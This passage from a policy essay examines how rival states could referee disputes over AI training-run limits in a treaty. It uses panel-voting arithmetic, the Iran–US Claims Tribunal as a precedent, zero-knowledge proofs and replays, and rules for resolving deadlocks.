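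The proposal is for a testing ground, not a neutral site, and Britain would be an awkward choice for a dispute between the United States and China. As evidence of the British institute's standing, Milton notes that it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Beijing could see that closeness to an American company as a reason to distrust the institute.

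But experiments don't need a neutral host. Milton recalls that around 1990 Britain staged mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. He suggests doing the same in British data centres, with government hackers trying to defeat the checks. Such a trial could use a worthless model and two teams playing State A and State B. The teams could practise delivering the disks, responding to a false fire alarm, carrying out a wipe on the eleventh day and returning State B's computer. The organisers could then write the lessons into a draft host agreement.

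## Dividing the referee's role among parties that distrust each other

State A and State B may never find an agency, machine or host country that both trust with the referee's whole job. They could instead divide it so that nobody decides the dispute alone. Several referees could answer the same question and vote, or separate bodies could each take one kind of duty.

### Two referees or three

Suppose each referee has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. Honest referees vote for the right answer, and corrupt ones all vote for the same wrong one. With three referees and a majority vote, the ruling is wrong if at least two are corrupt:

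3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Suppose the states appoint only two referees and require them to agree, and each referee independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. They can issue a wrong ruling only if both are corrupt, which happens in 1% of cases. But in 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) exactly one is corrupt, and there is no ruling.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | No ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One referee | 90% | 10% | – |
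| Two, who must agree | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Three, by majority | 97.2% | 2.8% | – |
| Three, unanimous | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% |
| Five, by majority | 99.1% | 0.9% | – |

The assumption that referees are independent is weak when the governments are rivals, because each will want a referee of its own. If each of those two referees always backs the state that appointed them, their votes cancel out and the neutral third referee decides alone. The risk of a wrong ruling is then back at 10%, and probably higher, because both governments know exactly whom to bribe or threaten.

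Adding more loyal referees on each side has no effect on the error, but adding neutral ones reduces it. On a panel with one member from each state and three neutrals, a majority needs two of the neutrals, so the error again falls to 2.8%. That gain disappears if the neutrals are likely to fail together, for example because all three come from countries that depend on trade with State B.

### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

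The United States and Iran created panels of this kind in January 1981, under the agreement that freed 52 American hostages. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague decides claims by citizens and companies of one country against the other's government, and some disputes between the two governments. The United States chooses three of its nine judges, Iran chooses three, and the other three come from other countries. A panel of three must have one judge from each group, under the text reprinted in the tribunal's *Tribunal Rules of Procedure* (2018).

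Richard Mosk, one of the first American judges, describes the system in *The Role of Party-Appointed Arbitrators in International Arbitration* (1988). When the two sides could not agree on a judge from a third country, the Chief Justice of the Netherlands Supreme Court chose one. The judges were not supposed to discuss the merits of a case with the governments that had appointed them. Mosk thinks government-appointed judges are useful even if they are not fully neutral, because they make sure the other judges understand each side's arguments and may make an award more acceptable to the loser.

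Their votes were far from independent. According to *A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence*, Iranian judges dissented from 150 of the 167 formal awards to the American side, while American judges dissented from 36 of the 145 to Iran. The Iranians therefore came close to the loyal referee in the example, and the Americans much less so. Part of the difference may be that most cases were claims against Iran's government. Mosk suggests that a judge from a revolutionary state might find it harder to vote against that government than an American would to vote against an American company.

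The neutral chair often had the deciding vote. Iran won 23% of the decisions chaired by the Swedish judge Gunnar Lagergren and 67% of those chaired by Bengt Broms of Finland. This gap explains why both governments cared so much about who chaired, but it does not prove bias, because the cases differed and 19 of the 29 decisions for Iran under Broms were unanimous.

These judges sometimes faced physical pressure. In September 1984 two Iranian judges assaulted a third-country judge, Nils Mangård, on the Tribunal's steps, and the Tribunal's work largely stopped for several months until Iran replaced the two attackers. In a later case, Iran challenged the impartiality of the Tribunal's president and another third-country judge after they had joined a majority against it, according to an excerpt in Caplan's *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports*. Part of Iran's complaint against the second judge was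 that he had earlier helped find the United States liable in the same matter.

The Tribunal nevertheless disposed of nearly all of its more than 3,800 claims, many through settlements. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Data Investigation of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence* (2019) argues that partisan voting did not make the Tribunal "political", and that open disagreement may have strengthened the majority's decisions. There is some evidence for this. Awards with a dissent averaged 9,500 words, compared with 3,500 for unanimous ones, and later awards cited them nearly twice as often.

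State A and State B should be careful about expecting the same success. The Tribunal paid American winners from a fund that started with $1 billion of Iranian assets, so it did not have to ask Tehran for the money each time. Most of its claims were also commercial. By late 2018, 37 years after the Tribunal began, the only claims still open were between the two governments. A dispute over a training run would also be between governments. A mixed panel seems a reasonable choice for questions of judgment, but the states should leave it as few questions as possible.

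### Letting everyone check the last step

When a dispute has been narrowed to one entry of a matrix product, State A can publish the 4,096 pairs of numbers used to compute it, and nobody needs to vote. This reveals at most 4,096 of the model's 100 billion weights, so State B would need more than 24 million disputes to collect them all. State A may worry more about the other number in each pair, which the model computed from its training data and which could reveal something about a secret document.

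If State A does not want to reveal the numbers behind certain published hashes, it could give a zero-knowledge proof instead. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties such a proof must have: an honest prover can always convince an honest checker, a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of proving something false, and the checker learns only that the statement is true. Here the statement would be that those numbers, multiplied and added in the agreed order, give the output that State A recorded.

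To see how this is possible, suppose State A claims that 4,096 products of whole numbers add up to v. A protocol called sumcheck splits the list into two halves. State A sends a short formula g, which should give the sum of the first half at g(0) and of the second half at g(1). The checker tests whether

g(0) + g(1) = v,

then picks a random number r and asks State A to prove the value of g(r), which mixes the two halves. If v was false, State A must have sent a false formula, and two different formulas of this simple kind agree at very few points. The value at r will therefore almost certainly be false too. Each round halves the list, so after 12 rounds only one value is left, which the checker compares with State A's commitment. Further cryptography hides the numbers State A sends along the way.

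The dispute game also narrows a large claim to a small one, but it needs a second party that has done the whole computation. Sumcheck uses random numbers instead. State A can generate them by hashing what it has already sent, so it can publish one finished proof for any government to check.

### What a proof would cost

Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a single fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on to the model takes two to four minutes on one data-centre chip. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The time needed to prove a run of a finished model seems to be falling quickly. The 803-second proof for a model with 13 billion weights took about 0.39 seconds per token, while the vendor of a newer system,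 Attestable, reports 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion. The two used different chips and settings, so the comparison is rough.

Rounding remains the main obstacle, and most of these systems prove a whole-number version of the model instead of the computation the chips did. In June 2026 three researchers in Paris proposed a way to prove the chips' own computation in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Their proof breaks each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and reproduces the chip's rounding after every addition. They estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the small equations that make up a proof. Ordinary sumcheck does not work on sums with rounding, so their method must handle the additions one at a time.

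To save work, the checker does not ask for a proof of every entry in a matrix. It picks 4,605 entries at random. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

0.99^4605 ≈ 10^−20.

In the table below, the second and fourth rows are Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimates for a model with 405 billion weights. The other two rows apply their figures to the 4,096 by 4,096 matrices from the earlier example.

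| What State A proves | Constraints | Time | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disputed entry | 1.3 × 10^7 | 13 seconds on one chip | Under one cent |
| 4,605 random entries of one operator | 2 × 10^10 | 20 seconds on 1,024 chips | $12 |
| Every entry of one operator | 6 × 10^12 | 1.7 hours on 1,024 chips | $3,500 |
| A whole training step, by sampling | 2.6 × 10^13 | 7 hours on 1,024 chips | $14,000 |

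The $12 proof would be poorly suited to a dispute over a single number. An operator of this size has about 16.8 million outputs, and if only one is wrong, 4,605 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. A dispute game can lead straight to that entry. Proving the entry then costs almost nothing, and with a proof, State A doesn't have to show the numbers to a foreign official. Combining the two methods therefore looks much better than using either alone.

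Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues go further and want State A to prove throughout the run that it is following a secret specification, with a running count of operations that cannot pass the cap. They put the extra cost of training at 2–10%, mostly for making the arithmetic repeatable, and believe a working demonstration is about 36 months away. That timeline is ambitious. The backward pass is the part of a training step that calculates how to change the weights, and nobody has yet produced such a proof for a language model's backward pass in the arithmetic that chips use. The researchers say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Their current design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several sites, and models that use only some of their weights for each token, an approach now common in frontier models.

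State A could still invent records and prove things about them, so the proposal also needs a device that monitors the traffic between State A's machines. Ideally, the checker would own this device.

### Claims about what a model can do

A treaty might also restrict what a model can do. Suppose it allows State A to keep a new model only if the model predicts how proteins bind to each other no better than an older, approved one. State A says the new model is worse at this, and State B says it is better. The referee has no first wrong step to look for, and checking a prediction takes a laboratory experiment.

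Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, extend the idea of refereed delegation, which Canetti helped to develop, to questions like this one. A weak referee has to choose the better of two models with the help of two strong parties, at least one of them honest. Let L(h) be the share of cases in which model h gives the wrong answer. With high probability, the referee picks a model for which

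L(h) ≤ (1 + ε) × the smaller of the two models' error rates.

If ε is 0.1 and the better model is wrong in 2% of cases, the referee's choice will be wrong in at most 2.2%. The referee needs to run only one experiment itself.

The referee can do this because the two parties check each other. Only inputs on which the models disagree matter, and these may be rare, so the parties help the referee draw a fair sample of them. When sampling requires a sum over all possible inputs, one party states the total and the sum for each half of the inputs. The other picks a half whose stated sum is wrong, and they split that half in the same way until a single input is left for the referee to check. Both parties then report what the experiments showed for the sampled inputs. If their reports differ, the referee repeats one of the disputed experiments and from then on believes whoever reported it correctly.

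The two parties, however, may have to go through every possible input. A prompt of just 13 characters, at eight bits each, has about 2 × 10^31 possible versions. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this if the guarantee is to hold for models with very low error rates. A looser guarantee requires much less work. If the referee tolerates an extra error of one percentage point, the parties need to run each model on roughly 10,000 inputs and do about 100 experiments, and the referee still needs only one query.

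State B would need a way to question State A's secret model, probably inside a closed facility. The result would hold only for the agreed type of question, and State A might have trained the model to do badly on those questions.

State A could manage without a second party by using the method of Liang and colleagues. State A commits to its model before the checker chooses test texts, so it can't adjust the model to the test. It then proves what score the model gets on those texts. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. But State A sees the test texts, so the checker can't keep them secret, and the checker can't tell from the score how many operations went into the training.

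### A separate body for each duty

The states could also split the referee's four kinds of duty (computation, custody, procedure and judgment) among different bodies. Some technical designs already separate some of these duties. Cankaya keeps the recording of evidence separate from its evaluation. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a design in which hardware creates commitments while State A trains at home, and a neutral data centre later checks the files against them. Harack adds another reason to keep human assessors away from secret files: both sides can inspect every byte of a program, but they can't inspect a person that way.

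Dividing the work does not always make it safer. If four bodies are all necessary and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, there is a 34% chance that at least one will fail (1 − 0.9⁴). One body's failure can also spread to the others. If the body in charge of custody accepts forged records, the other three will confirm the forgery even if they work honestly. Division helps where outsiders can check what each body produces.

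| Duty | Who could do it | What keeps them honest |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Every treaty member stores State A's hashes; State A keeps the files; devices on its network cables record traffic | A changed hash would not match the other copies |
| Computation | Duplicate machines in a guarded room on State A's soil | If the machines disagree, a dispute game leads to one entry that anyone can check |
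| Procedure | A registrar from a third country, with fixed deadlines | The log is public and the rules leave little to decide |
| Judgment | One member from each state and three neutrals | They publish reasons and signed dissents |

Storing the hashes is the easiest duty to share. State A can send them to a hundred governments without revealing the data behind them, so no single archive has to be trustworthy.

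Evidence from the real world is harder to share. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs are impossible in general for computations that depend on an outside source, such as a physical experiment or a human judgment, but become possible if the source attaches a cryptographic signature to each answer. The recording devices on State A's cables should therefore sign everything they record. State A could then prove a claim about the traffic, such as how many training steps it contained, without showing anyone the traffic.

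A state might find it easy to interfere through the registrar's office. Mosk quotes an American official at the Claims Tribunal whose Iranian counterpart believed that Iran could simply withdraw staff from its registry. State A and State B could reduce this risk by choosing the registrar when they sign the treaty and paying the salary years in advance.

### State B's complaint, step by step

State B complains that State A used batches 30% larger than it declared. The registrar logs the complaint and asks each state for a secret random number. Together the numbers select five of State A's 100 intervals, and State A loads the files for those intervals into the guarded room.

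After about 12 days, the machines supplied by State B and a third country have reproduced State A's checkpoints in four of the five intervals. In the fifth, they get a different result, while the result from State A's own machine matches State A's records. The machines then play a dispute game, which narrows the disagreement to step 63,418 and then to one entry in one matrix product. State A has five days to publish the inputs or give a proof. It publishes the inputs, and any government that does the calculation can see that State A's number is wrong. So far, nobody has had to rely on the registrar's opinion or on a panel.

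The panel then has to decide what the wrong number means. Larger batches throughout the run would have spoiled all five intervals, so one mismatch does little to support State B's complaint. A hardware fault is quite likely. Studies of memory errors suggested that State A's run would probably have none, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use figures for silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without any warning. They put the rate at one event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. State A's run took about 555,000 chip-hours, so it should contain between 6 and 56 such events. If every event changed a checkpoint, the chance of at least one in the five sampled intervals would be

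1 − e^(−0.28) = 24% at the lower rate, and 1 − e^(−2.8) = 94% at the higher one.

An honest State A could therefore easily fail the check, so the panel should order replays of more intervals before drawing any conclusion. The treaty should also let a replay continue from the wrong value, so that an early fault does not hide deliberate cheating later.

This procedure can stall in several places. The states may fail to agree on the neutral members, in which case an outside authority can appoint them, as one did for the Tribunal and would under the IAEA's arbitration clause. State A might not deliver the files, or might wipe the machines. A panel member might resign on a government's orders to prevent a ruling. Mosk describes this as a known problem in arbitration between states, and the treaty could allow the remaining members to continue. State B could also drop the argument about batches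 and claim, based on secret intelligence, that State A trained another model elsewhere. The machines in the guarded room could not be used to test that claim, and the panel might split over how much weight to give the intelligence.

### Who should win a deadlock

When no ruling comes, the treaty needs a default. Under a rule that favours the claimant, State A's claim stands unless somebody disproves it. Under one that favours the challenger, the claim fails unless State A proves it. With two referees who must agree, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt and voting for the wrong side, the choice has a large effect:

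| Default after a deadlock | A guilty State A escapes | An innocent State A loses |
|---|---|---|
| The claim stands | 19% | 1% |
| The claim fails | 1% | 19% |

If each state appoints one of the two referees and both referees side with their own state, every dispute ends in deadlock, and the outcome is always the default that the rules set for a deadlock.

Which default is better depends partly on which mistake is worse. Let M be the harm from a missed violation, F the harm from a false finding, and c the chance that State A cheated, given that the process has deadlocked. Favouring the challenger does less harm if

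c > F / (F + M).

If a missed violation is four times as bad as a false finding, a deadlock should count against State A when the probability that State A is guilty, given the deadlock, is above 20%. But that probability depends on the rule for deadlocks. If deadlock clears State A, a guilty State A will try to cause one, so deadlocks will become a sign of guilt. If deadlock condemns State A, State B will cause deadlocks whether or not State A is guilty, so they will be weak evidence of guilt.

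A single default for the whole treaty is therefore a mistake. It would be better to rule against whichever state failed to do something within its power. If State A does not deliver files it committed to, or will neither publish nor prove the disputed entry, its claim fails. If State B does not replace its machine after a breakdown, or refuses to reveal its random number, the complaint lapses. A mismatch alone should not trigger a default, because honest runs might often produce one.

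If both states cooperated and the panel still could not decide, the claim should stand for the time being, with more replays and closer monitoring of State A's next runs. State A would have little reason to cause a deadlock deliberately, and State B would gain some information from it but could not use it to shut down State A's training.

A default also has to take effect without another vote, or the loser will use that vote to block it. The Claims Tribunal's fund worked this way for years because the money was already outside Iran's control. Iran was supposed to refill the fund whenever it fell below $500 million, but from the 1990s it did not. If State A and State B each leave a deposit with a third country, they should pay the full amount at the start.
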